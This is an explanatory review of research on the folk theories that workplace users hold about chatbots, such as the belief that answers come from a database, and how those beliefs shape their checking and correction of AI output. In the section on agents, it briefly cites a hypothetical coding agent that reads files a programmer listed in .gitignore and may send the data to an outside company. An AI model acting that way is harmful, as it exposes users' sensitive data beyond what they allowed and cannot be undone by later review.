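# What workplace users believe about language models, and how it affects their oversight

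## What folk theories are and how they bear on checking AI output

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then produces answers piece by piece. Writing assistants in office software and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Most people who use them at work have never studied how they function, so they form their own explanations. They may believe, for example, that a chatbot looks facts up or that it can report why it gave an answer. Researchers call such explanations folk theories. These theories can affect oversight, which is a user's ability to notice, question and correct faulty output before it does harm. Someone who thinks that every answer comes from a database, for instance, has little reason to check the answers.

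People with more accurate theories may not check AI output more carefully. Someone can hold a mistaken theory and still check carefully, or hold an accurate one and be in too much of a hurry to do so. The best-known early study of a folk theory, which concerned home heating, showed that a wrong belief need not lead to a bad result.

### The thermostat

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, studied how Americans use their home thermostats. He interviewed members of 30 Michigan households about energy in general and another 12 people about thermostats, and inferred two theories from how they talked. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, turning the dial further makes the furnace put out more heat per minute, like pressing a gas pedal. Heating engineers consider the feedback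 theory simplified but right. The valve theory is false because the furnace runs at one speed whatever the setting.

Kempton called both of them folk theories. "Folk" meant that a social group shares them and that people pick them up from everyday experience or from each other. "Theory" meant that they apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide what people do.

The valve theory leads people to use a thermostat in specific ways. Someone who holds it and comes home to a cold house turns the dial well past the temperature they want, to warm the rooms faster, and turns it down later. They also adjust the dial often, because they believe the temperature stays even only if a person controls it. Kempton compared these predictions with automatic hourly records of thermostat settings in New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed at waking, at bedtime and around meals.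 In another, somebody moved the dial at least once an hour whenever anyone was awake.

The valve theory, though wrong, often served people well. It correctly predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. The theory therefore gives people a good reason to turn the heating down at night. One woman's husband started from the correct theory but wrongly argued that turning it down saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm everything up again. Kempton thought that converting everyone to the feedback theory would save them some adjusting of the dial but risk a far larger loss if they stopped turning it down at night. People were also hard to convert, and three told him they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory.

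Kempton's interviews and his thermostat records came from different households, a gap that recurs in research on chatbots. Nobody knows what the hourly adjuster believed, and Kempton allowed that a family quarrel over the temperature could have produced the same record. He based his estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory on what his 12 interviewees told him and on two other small studies. Some people also rarely adjust their heating, whatever their theory. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the radiator settings in 47 flats for a year, and in about a quarter of the households hardly anyone touched the controls.

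### Mental models and social media feeds

Psychologists were meanwhile working with a related idea, the mental model, which is a person's internal picture of a system that lets them predict what it will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. Their mental models were incomplete and unstable, and they confused the features of different calculators. They pressed the clear button several times on calculators that didn't need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results that the calculator could have stored, because she was afraid of wiping its memory.

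This is a case of too little trust, but a fairly sensible one. In Norman's reading, an extra key press takes almost no effort, and a single rule that works on every calculator saves the user from remembering how each one works. An office worker can benefit from a habit of checking everything in the same way, provided each check takes about as little effort as a key press.

In the 2010s researchers applied these ideas to social media, where software selects the posts that each user sees. *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in the News Feed* (2014) found that 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know that an algorithm was involved, so they had no theory of how it worked. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a later interview study with 40 users, recorded ten folk theories of the feed and found that users made plans based on them. A typical theory might start when someone notices that they only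 see posts from friends whose posts they comment on, and concludes that commenting drives the selection. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), by DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, drew on interviews with 28 young adults and found that most had pieced their theories together from several sources, on and off the platform. Some held their theories more loosely than others. DeVito and colleagues argue that a theory is "good enough" for a person if it helps them reach a goal, whether or not it is correct.

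They also distinguish a mental model, which is something like a working blueprint of a system, from a folk theory, which is a looser and broader set of guiding beliefs about the whole. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, borrow a distinction from earlier work on music recommenders between functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, and structural ones, which also cover how it works inside. They review research on cars in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it became unsafe than drivers who knew only the buttons. Experiments are needed to show whether structural knowledge helps LLM users in the same way.

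### How a chatbot produces an answer

To judge a belief about chatbots false, we need an account of what they do, starting with how they are trained. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model that has to finish the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first, its guesses are close to random. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that determine its output, in small steps, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. Developers then adjust the same parameters further, using example answers and human ratings of the model's replies. After that, the parameters stay fixed while people use the product.

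When a user types a question, the product combines it with the earlier conversation and instructions that the user usually does not see. The model uses all this text, called the context, to compute a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. A selection rule picks a piece and adds it to the text, usually with some element of chance, so the same question can get different answers. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. No step compares a sentence with a record of facts, so the model can produce a hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or has no source.

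Many products add a third stage, retrieval. The model writes a search query, and the product runs the search and adds the resulting pages to the context. The model then generates text the same way as before, but can now draw on those pages. Other tools, such as those that run calculations or open a company's files, work the same way.

OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases" and tells users that the models keep no copies of their training text. This is a useful correction but also a simplification, because models sometimes reproduce passages word for word (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*).

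### When "it looks things up" is true

Lin reviews user studies which found that people confuse generating text with searching for it. How wrong they are depends on the product, the question and sometimes the employer.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four companies' models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Such differences are partly due to the instructions that companies write for their models. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. They also collected real conversations from volunteers, and about 6% of the 690,754 exchanges with ChatGPT involved a web search. The share was higher for travel questions than for health questions. A user who assumed that ChatGPT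 had looked something up on the web would have been wrong about most of these exchanges, though the share that involved a search was rising over time.

Even after a search, the belief is only partly true. Amani and colleagues broke the answers into single claims and found that upwards of 15% to 20% matched no page that the search had returned. Those claims also scored worst for accuracy. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting link right beside them. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Searching did not always help. It raised GPT-5.3-chat's accuracy score from 2.81 to 3.50 on the prompts for which that model chose to search, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with search switched off.

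*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared chatbots with and without web search on multiple-choice questions about recent news. They got 89% to 97% right with search and 51% to 61% right without it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. A user who tried a few questions on a chatbot with no web access could easily get enough right answers to conclude that it was reading the news.

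At work, the employer may decide whether a chatbot can search the web. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, an administrator can switch web search off, and then ChatGPT will not search even when a user asks it to. Some workplaces get a version that searches OpenAI's stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. Microsoft also lets each organisation decide whether its 365 Copilot assistant uses the web. When it does, a button under the answer shows the exact query and the sources. The same belief about whether a product searches the web can therefore be right at one firm and wrong at another. It is more useful to know whether a search ran for the answer on the screen, and what it searched.

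### Experts hold folk theories too

Lin argues that people with technical training can hold folk theories too. "Folk" describes the kind of explanation, and a researcher who can write out the mathematics may still reason from a slogan. He sorts these slogans into six misconceptions, each of which starts from something true.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | They learn by predicting the next piece of text | Further training and tools change what the finished product can do |
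| They give the average of the internet | They learn the patterns of a very large body of text | Bland answers come largely from prompts and settings, which can change |
| They just memorise their training data | Some output repeats that data word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Parameters stay fixed during use, but a product may store notes separately | Information can sit in the parameters, the current conversation or outside storage |
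| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do put separate filters around the model | The training itself changes the parameters that hold the model's knowledge |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well is separate from having beliefs or aims |

Lin's examples of expert error come from academic publishers. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both warn authors that some models cover a topic incompletely because their training data stop at a certain date. Lin objects that this ignores retrieval, which can bring in newer material. The warning is the opposite of the database belief and errs towards too little trust.

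The objection is partly fair, but the publishers wrote "some" models, and their warning is correct for a product with search switched off. Lin's taxonomy also relies on chosen examples. It makes a good case that informed people use these slogans, but it doesn't measure whether those people check AI output differently.

### From belief to correction

A belief affects finished work only through what the person does next. They decide whether and how to check the output. The check may catch an error or miss it, and the person still has to correct any error it catches. A false belief can do harm at each of these points, by making the person trust the output too much or too little. Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot how much notice an employer must give before dismissing someone, and the answer gives a number of weeks and cites a statute.

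A user who thinks the chatbot looked up a figure may not check it, and may then act on a wrong answer, which is called overreliance. If she thinks chatbots make everything up, she may reject a correct answer, which is called underreliance, or spend an hour on research when a linked government page would have confirmed the figure in a minute.

She may also decide to check the output but choose a method that cannot reveal the error. Someone who believes that a model can inspect its own workings may feel that asking the chatbot whether it is sure provides a second opinion. To verify the output, she has to compare it with something other than itself, in this case the statute. A user who distrusts the model may make a different mistake and do far more checking than the risk justifies. Norman's calculator users lost a second on their extra key presses, but a call to a lawyer takes more time and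 money.

A user with a mistaken folk theory can choose the right check and still reach the wrong conclusion. A manager who treats a reference as proof may open the link, see that the statute exists and stop before reading the section on notice periods. One who expects every answer to be out of date may assume the chatbot's figure is wrong because it differs from the one she remembers, when in fact the law has changed.

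Correction can also fail. A user who believes the chatbot learns from her conversations may tell it the right figure and assume a colleague will get that figure next week. The colleague will get it only if the product stores the correction and inserts it into later prompts. A manager who already distrusts the tool may discard ten sound pages over one wrong number.

Because these steps are separate, results can improve even if beliefs don't. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. In a follow-up with the same cases, the physician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments.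 Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin credits the new workflow. What the physicians believed about GPT-4 is unknown, but the result suggests that rearranging the later steps can help a good deal.

### Why beliefs about agents are harder to study

The steps from belief to correction assume that the user can check an answer before it has any effect. That assumption is weaker for agents, which are LLM-based systems that take actions such as editing files or using websites. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a description of a workshop planned for 2027, gives the example of a programmer who lists sensitive files in a `.gitignore` file, which tells the version-control program Git to ignore them. The programmer assumes that a coding agent will ignore them too. If the agent reads them anyway, the data may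 go to an outside company, and reviewing the agent's code afterwards cannot undo that.

Sanchez and colleagues also see problems in how researchers study mental models. Some studies interview people, while others ask them to think aloud, predict what a system will do or draw how it works, and each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. Researchers also use "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably. Results are therefore hard to compare, and agents add to the difficulty because they are opaque and change as people use them.

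Kempton ran into another, older difficulty with one of his informants, a well-educated man he calls Bill. Bill explained the valve theory in detail while insisting that he was ignorant about thermostats. Under questioning, he worked out a version of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that the questions had forced that theory on him, that he had since forgotten it, and that he had probably gone back to using the dial as before.

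## Interviews and focus groups: what users believe and how they check

Kempton's informant Bill worked out a theory of his parents' furnace because someone kept asking him about it. Interviews about chatbots can likewise lead people to form theories they didn't have before. Researchers still use interviews because they can ask about a belief and a habit in one conversation and hear how the person connects the two. They also have little other evidence. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that few researchers have studied how people check AI output in ordinary settings.

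### Theories among the general public

People put together their theories of chatbots from several sources, much as social media users did with theories of their feeds. Li, Kim and Lou (2026, *Into the black box*) analysed focus groups whose participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it works, what its character is like and what users can expect of it. The participants based these theories on their own use of chatbots, comparisons with familiar objects and terms they had come across, such as "machine learning".

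People can easily form a wrong theory from a correct term. For example, someone who takes "learning" in its everyday sense may expect a chatbot to learn from their corrections. Li and colleagues conclude that folk theories shape the strategies people use with chatbots. But participants in a focus group hear each other's theories, so some may leave with a new one.

Other theories concern what happens to the user's own data. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to book a New York hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, and then to draw where their information had gone. Gemini used Google's own hotel search, while ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. The researchers found four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot. In one, the chatbot represented its parent company.

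Participants had a simpler and more uniform picture of the ChatGPT arrangement than of Gemini. They also trusted it more, although people usually trust a company's own services more than a third party's. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra trust to the simpler picture, but the study had 21 participants and one product of each kind, so the difference could equally reflect what participants thought of Google. The booking was also partly staged, since the researchers supplied the prompts and fake personal details and stopped everyone before it went through.

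These beliefs affect privacy more than accuracy, and they matter before there is any answer to check. A user who misunderstands where data goes may type in customer details that should have stayed in the company.

### Links as a guarantee

In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news at least fairly closely. Most used chatbots alongside news sites, search engines and official sources, according to CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026). According to CNTI's *About This Study*, interviewees shared their screens and went through some of their past queries, so the researchers saw some real use as well as hearing about it.

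Interviewees often talked about what a chatbot "knows" or "thinks". For some, this was only shorthand. But CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that comparing chatbots with people led many to assume that a chatbot has read and understood any web page it lists as a source, and that its answer must agree with that page.

Because of that belief, interviewees typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links, and judged the answer by the websites they saw there. Few clicked through. One American reasoned that there was no need to double-check because you always could. Some interviewees thought an answer with sources from different political sides must be neutral, and only one of the 53 wondered how much weight the chatbot had given to each source.

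The names of the cited websites help a user judge an answer, since a health answer based on a hospital's pages is more likely to be reliable than one based on a forum. But they don't show whether the answer matches the pages, so a user who only looks at the list will miss the unsupported claims that Amani and colleagues found. It would take experiments, not interviews, to establish whether people would check more if the links weren't there.

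### Surprise and high stakes

When CNTI's interviewees checked an answer, it was usually because it surprised them or because a mistake would have serious consequences. Many said they looked into an answer only if it felt wrong. One Indian interviewee, for example, checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold trends matched their own thinking. For questions about legal rights or procedures, people went to government websites or law firms. An American said they relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't care much about.

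High stakes are a better trigger for checking than surprise, because they direct effort to where an error would do the most harm, whatever the user knows. Surprise depends on prior knowledge. One interviewee had recently asked about college football games and received last year's schedule, a mistake that someone new to the sport might have missed. Another noticed that all the linked articles dated from early 2024, and a third noticed that the articles about a fast-moving story were a month old. They caught these problems because they already followed the subject.

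CNTI describes relying on surprise to spot errors as confirmation bias. That seems a little harsh on people who know their subject, because a conflict with what they know is real evidence of an error. But the term fits the gold investor, who would accept an answer that matched a mistaken view of the market.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews earlier research that also suggests whether people check an answer depends on how relevant it is to them and what an error might lead to. They rarely check systematically. Most of that research used set tasks in controlled settings. The CNTI interviews are useful support because they covered queries that people had chosen for themselves.

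Seeing errors seems to make people more careful with chatbots without making them stop using them. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who had answered their survey about false or misleading answers from ChatGPT. Some had started with little trust and gained more as they saw how useful the tool was, while others noticed inaccuracies, lost trust and became more careful. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees remembered getting wrong information from a chatbot at some point, but they kept using chatbots. They tended to correct the chatbot gently and try again, and did not show the news media the same patience.

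However, few of them could describe a specific error. People who only vaguely remember that chatbots sometimes get things wrong can't tell from that which answers to check, while someone who remembers getting an outdated football schedule at least knows to check the dates.

### Checks that come with the job

Workers often already had ways of catching errors before chatbots existed. For *Controlling Context* (2025), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 17 hardware and software engineers at a large chip maker. All were heavy users of the company's in-house chatbots, which ran on GPT models like those behind ChatGPT and had been available for about six months. The researchers, themselves Intel employees, expected accuracy to be the engineers' main concern. Seven engineers had opinions about it, but none saw inaccuracy as a reason to avoid the tools.

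The engineers could be relaxed because their code still had to pass review by colleagues and unit tests, which run a small piece of a program to check that it does what it should. In chip design, this kind of validation takes up more than half of the development effort. Eleven engineers complained that the chatbots misread tables or documents and nine that the answers were too generic, while only five mentioned hallucinations.

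Several engineers believed that chatbots become erratic when they have too much to deal with. One said that a chatbot did well with 10 to 20 lines of code but could go "off the rails" with 100. The engineers therefore asked for one function at a time, and one explained that this also made it possible to test whether each function did the right thing. Like Kempton's valve theory, the belief supports a good habit whether or not it is accurate, because a short function is easier to test than a long program.

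The unit tests only cover code, though, and the use that came up most often in the interviews was summarising meetings. There were three mentions of errors about who had attended a meeting. The engineers' confidence is well founded for code but may be less so for the rest of their work.

For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. A partner at a Kenyan law firm considered ChatGPT "dated" and refused to rely on it for legal research unless its makers undertook to keep up with parliamentary reports. The partner told staff to use AI only as a starting point and then go back to the statutes. The firm's librarian checked legislation against the official Gazette and with the government printers.

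The partner's belief was largely right in 2023. Another participant said that the version of ChatGPT they used had data only up to about September 2021. Retrieval has since made the belief less accurate, but the librarian's check still works because it compares the answer with the law itself, which would catch an invented statute as well as an old one. The check was also an established practice at the firm and may well have begun before anyone there had heard of ChatGPT. If so, the belief gives the partner a reason to keep the check but did not cause it.

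For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada, including a physician, a pharmacist and an accountant. A radiologist in the study described a similar approach. Faced with an unfamiliar tumour and no patient history, the radiologist sometimes asks ChatGPT what it might be. The radiologist isn't sure whether to trust the answer, so treats it as a starting point and looks up the suggestions in STATdx, a radiology reference work. STATdx often lists other conditions that look similar, so this check can turn up a diagnosis that ChatGPT left out.

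In these cases, people rely mainly on their knowledge of the subject to check the output. An earlier study of data analysts, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), suggests the same, with the advantage that the researchers watched people check. They gave analysts realistic questions and AI-produced analyses. The analysts often ran quick sanity checks on the data. To verify how the AI had grouped the records and calculated its results, they had to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts. Knowing how a language model picks its next word would hardly have helped them notice a total that covered the wrong group of customers. The models of 2023 made different mistakes from current ones, but the need for subject knowledge doesn't depend on the model.

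### Dead references and hidden sources

Several of the African workers had learned to distrust the references chatbots gave them. A sales and marketing lead in Kenya found that the links always led to an error page. The lead concluded that the answer was "not wrong" but that its source did not exist, and looked for other references to defend it. Abdulhamid and colleagues count this as part of "release work", the effort of making an AI-assisted draft defensible before it goes to a client.

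This routine is more thorough than glancing at a list of links, but someone looking to confirm a claim they have already accepted may stop at the first page that supports it. The sales lead would have run a stricter test by searching for the answer without the chatbot's claim in mind.

The contrast with CNTI's interviewees, who trusted links they hadn't opened, may be partly due to differences between the products. In 2023 many chatbots answered without searching and could make up a web address, whereas a chatbot that has just run a search can list pages that exist. The work may also matter, since a client might ask the sales lead where a figure came from, while someone reading the news at home is rarely asked that.

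A user may adopt a strict rule because of hearsay alone. The head of a creative writing business in Kenya had never noticed an error in ChatGPT's answers but had "heard of cases" of it confidently explaining a wrong answer, and so used Google for facts and research and kept ChatGPT for other tasks. This rule is cautious, perhaps more than some questions require, but a search takes little effort.

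It can be harder to work out what a company's own chatbot draws on. A biological scientist in the *Context Collapse* interviews thought that the chatbot at work could access information about the company's products. When asked about this, the scientist said that staff were free to type in whatever they wanted. But being allowed to enter confidential information doesn't mean that the chatbot can look any up. Someone who confuses the two might mistake a general answer for one based on company files, and so not open those files.

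The physician in the same interviews used OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, and described it as basically a faster way to search PubMed, an index of medical research. On a typical ward round, a senior doctor might ask whether a patient with chronic kidney disease could start taking the drug Entresto. The physician would look it up while the others moved on to the patient's next problem, and would have an answer within about 30 seconds. In this example, the physician judged that starting the drug was fine but suggested waiting for that day's heart scan first.

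The physician's theory is a version of the belief that chatbots look things up, and it is partly true of a tool that retrieves papers. But a person who thinks of the answer as a search result may treat it as they would treat the paper, when it is a new text that the language model wrote about the paper. That text may leave out that the trial excluded patients like this one. The scan helps protect the patient, but it doesn't check the answer against the research.

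### Asking another chatbot

The most common check among CNTI's interviewees seemed to be comparing the answers of two chatbots. A financial consultant interviewed by Abdulhamid and colleagues gave the same prompt to three chatbots. A Nigerian trainer in the power sector also used several tools and kept what their answers had in common. Where the answers differed, the trainer chose whatever seemed most suitable for the trainees.

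This routine makes sense to someone who believes that each chatbot makes its own mistakes. When two answers disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the user has learned that with little effort. Agreement is weaker evidence, because chatbots from different companies are trained on much of the same public text and may find the same web pages, so they can repeat the same error. Disagreement also leaves the user to decide which answer is right. A legal professional who challenged one of ChatGPT's answers received a different one and wondered which to believe.

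Some of CNTI's interviewees tried to prevent errors by telling the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references. That may change which pages the chatbot draws on, but the user still has to trust that the answer matches them. Others asked a chatbot to recommend good sources and then read those sources themselves, which was a better use of their effort because they no longer relied on the chatbot's account of them.

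### Work that people leave unchecked

People also decide that some output doesn't need checking. Moss and colleagues found in their 2026 interviews that professionals often chose tasks where an answer only had to be "good enough" or where there was no single right answer. For instance, a lawyer used a chatbot for brainstorming, and an accountant used one to find new ways to explain a familiar topic. A research analyst asked for eight-sentence summaries and edited them down to the two or three sentences that went into a newsletter.

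These tasks are less alike than they seem. A bad idea in a brainstorming session does no harm unless someone acts on it. But a summary can misstate what an article says, and an editor who shortens the summary without having read the article won't notice the error. When the output reports facts, the belief that the task has no right answer is therefore worth questioning.

A web content writer in the same study was sure that customers read the texts and looked for serious problems. The writer also noted that customers hardly ever asked for revisions any more. Moss and colleagues cite this as a case of using AI for clients who are unlikely to look closely. The customers may assume that the writer has already checked the text.

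Oversight is more difficult when users can't check the work themselves. The power-sector trainer warned against using AI outside one's own area of expertise, because "you cannot review it, you cannot check". A partner in a Nigerian contracting business used AI this way on a joint proposal in a field where the partner had little experience, and felt they had contributed far more than people who knew the field. Abdulhamid and colleagues point out that they can't tell from the interview whether the contribution was sound or only well written, and the partner wasn't in a good position to tell either.

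### Hiding AI use from colleagues

Some users check AI output with colleagues or supervisors. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers, such as analysts, lawyers and marketing staff, in December 2024 and January 2025 for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*. An accountant said that she had to confirm ChatGPT's answers with senior staff or colleagues. A human resources officer went over her AI-assisted work with her supervisor, who wasn't keen on AI and so may have been a fairly critical reader.

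This only works if colleagues know about the AI, and many interviewees hid their use of it. They believed that AI output is recognisable. Programmers looked for code with too many comments, and others noticed overused words such as "delves" or writing that seemed a little average. Some were proud of their skill at removing these signs. One lecturer, who remarked that nobody knows you've used AI if you're very clever, used the guidelines for spotting it in students' essays to remove the same words from his own writing.

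Xia and colleagues distinguish two motives, which they call concealment and critique. Concealment is a response to stigma. For example, a trainee solicitor kept quiet about AI because her older colleagues looked down on it and would have told her to use books. Critique is an effort to improve the work. People who could see what was wrong with AI output and fix it felt that this proved their expertise, to others or to themselves. One person can have both motives at once.

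Critique can be a form of oversight. A bid writer knew that ChatGPT did not understand which points a tender should emphasise, and someone who rewrites a draft for that reason is likely to read it closely. But the signs of AI that people remove are often stylistic. Removing the words on the lecturer's list, such as "delves", would not correct an invented reference. If people come to believe that a text is good once it no longer sounds like AI, they may spend their effort checking its style rather than its content.

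Hiding AI use also misleads the people who might have caught an error. When a colleague asked a social media manager for help with an Excel formula, he got the solution from an AI tool without telling her, and she thought he was "a genius". He liked this because she and others would keep coming to him. The formula may have been correct, but she had reason to think he understood it, and so had less reason to test it than if she had known it came from an AI tool.

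The bid writer could often tell when colleagues had pasted in an answer from ChatGPT, and she teased them to make the point that they hadn't done the work. Her informal check misses anyone who edits out the signs of ChatGPT, even if they leave the errors in.

Colleagues who don't talk about AI also lose the chance to learn from each other. A software architect said that his team discussed AI in its weekly meetings, and that one discussion gave him the idea of using Microsoft's Copilot for unit tests. Xia and colleagues argue that silence about AI makes it harder for an organisation to detect errors, which is plausible, but they did not measure how many errors went undetected.

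Xia and colleagues treat editing AI output as something that can hide the use of AI, but *The Fabricated Front* (2026) classifies such editing differently. The study analyses 1,250 interviews about AI at work, from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, to examine when AI makes it harder for colleagues to judge a person's performance. Its coding scheme counts workers as resisting this opacity if they edit an AI-drafted email to sound like themselves, and as producing it if they send the draft unedited.

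Both views make sense, because colleagues want to know different things. An edited email shows more of the sender's voice but makes it harder to tell how it was written, which colleagues need to know to decide how carefully to check the sender's figures. The sender could tell them in a short note which parts came from AI, and still write in their own style.

### Limits of what people report

Interviews are good at showing how a belief and a practice fit together in a person's own account, but they are a poor guide to how common either is. CNTI says its interviews don't allow generalisations about how frequent a behaviour is. Even counts need care, because they may not be counts of people. The chip study lists 18 mentions of meeting summaries but had only 17 engineers, so that figure counts comments.

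The researchers also recruited people who already used AI regularly. CNTI and Xia and colleagues required weekly use, and Abdulhamid and colleagues required use at least three times a week over six months. The chip engineers had each generated more than 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) in 30 days. These samples exclude anyone who tried a chatbot, noticed a mistake and stopped using it, so they provide little evidence about the most extreme cases of too little trust.

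Doing more interviews doesn't solve the problem of incomplete accounts. An AI conducted the 1,250 interviews in *The Fabricated Front*, which took 10 to 15 minutes each, while those in Kenya and Nigeria took 60 to 90 minutes. If a worker mentioned using AI for emails but didn't say whether the text reflected their own voice, the researchers couldn't go back and ask, so they could only record that it might be opaque to colleagues.

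The interviewer can influence the answers too. CNTI acknowledges that its researchers know a lot about journalism and are fond of it, and that this may have affected the conversations. An interviewee who senses that the interviewer cares about sources might describe more checking than they usually do. Watching people go through their old queries reduces this problem, since it's harder to make up a habit while sharing a screen. But the demonstrations in Kenya and Nigeria varied too much from person to person to serve as a record of behaviour, so the researchers relied on what people told them.

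It is hard to learn from an interview whether a check works, because people can only report the errors they noticed. A financial consultant told Abdulhamid and colleagues that they always cross-checked an answer before using it. They may well have done so, but nobody compared the results with the right answers. A data analyst told Xia and colleagues that she used to be amazed by the spreadsheet formulas ChatGPT wrote for her, until she tried them and found they were wrong. She now reads each one critically before she uses it. If a formula had run smoothly and produced a believable but incorrect total, she would not have known there was an error to report.

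## Surveys: how common the beliefs are and how much checking people report

Interviews can reveal a belief, but they can't show how many people hold it. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about AI and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. They published the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?*

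### The database belief

The pollsters asked what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt. The most popular answer, chosen by 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that the chatbot guesses what words should come next based on patterns it has learned.

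Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing next-word guessing. People don't seem to learn how a chatbot works by using one, perhaps because an answer looks much the same however it was produced.

The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know", and some of them probably guessed. People who have never thought about the question are more likely to pick whatever sounds sensible, such as looking up the answer in a database. Some of the 45% who chose the database may therefore have come up with a theory only because someone asked, like Kempton's informant Bill. If the guessers had instead spread evenly over the four options, they could have made up at most 24% of the sample, because only 6% of people chose the human writer, and at least 39% would have chosen the database for a reason.

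Some of the people who chose the database may also have been partly right. Next-word guessing is a fair description even of a product that searches the web, but none of the options described a chatbot that finds web pages and then writes an answer from them. Someone who had seen ChatGPT list its sources might have picked the database as the closest match. They would have been right that the product had looked something up, even though it hadn't retrieved an "exact answer".

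This more generous reading applies to only a minority of conversations, since few of the ChatGPT exchanges that Amani and colleagues collected involved a web search. Still, the 45% includes both people who think every answer already exists somewhere and people who have noticed that chatbots can search the web. The first group has less reason to check whether an answer matches its sources. The survey question would have been better with web search as a separate option.

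More people knew how a model learns to write. Of those asked, 39% chose the answer that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users did better on this question than other people. They can know that a model learns from text and still hold the database belief, if they assume that the model keeps everything it has read and looks up answers there.

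### Awareness of mistakes

Mishra also reports that 51% of respondents knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", while 21% thought it means the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it means too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. He concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. However, the question tested whether people knew the term, and someone can know that chatbots invent things without having heard it.

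A survey that avoided the jargon found much more awareness that AI makes mistakes. In May 2025 Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work at Google and two at the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 US adults who matched the population on age, income and other characteristics. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said it rarely does and 2% said it never does. Most also thought that it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist.

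People who used AI and people who didn't were about equally aware of mistakes. People who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with people who weren't familiar with it. They also had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results highly, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true ratio could be close to 1.

These two beliefs are compatible. A person who uses a chatbot every day has more chances both to see it fail and to find tasks it does well. So someone can know that AI makes mistakes and still trust the answer in front of them. To decide what to check, they need to know which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. Some respondents asked for this information, including one who wanted to know which categories were more reliable.

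### What people mean by checking

Kelley and colleagues also asked an open question about whether people checked results from generative AI and, if so, why and how. They received 951 replies, almost exactly the number of respondents who reported using AI, and excluded 61 as irrelevant. Of the remaining 890, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they "always" check and 28% who answered with a general yes. Another 24% checked rarely or not at all.

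People who say they "always" check may still make exceptions. One respondent wrote that they always checked if they weren't sure, but might not bother when they knew the subject well. Classifying such replies required judgment, and a single researcher did most of this work, consulting one colleague.

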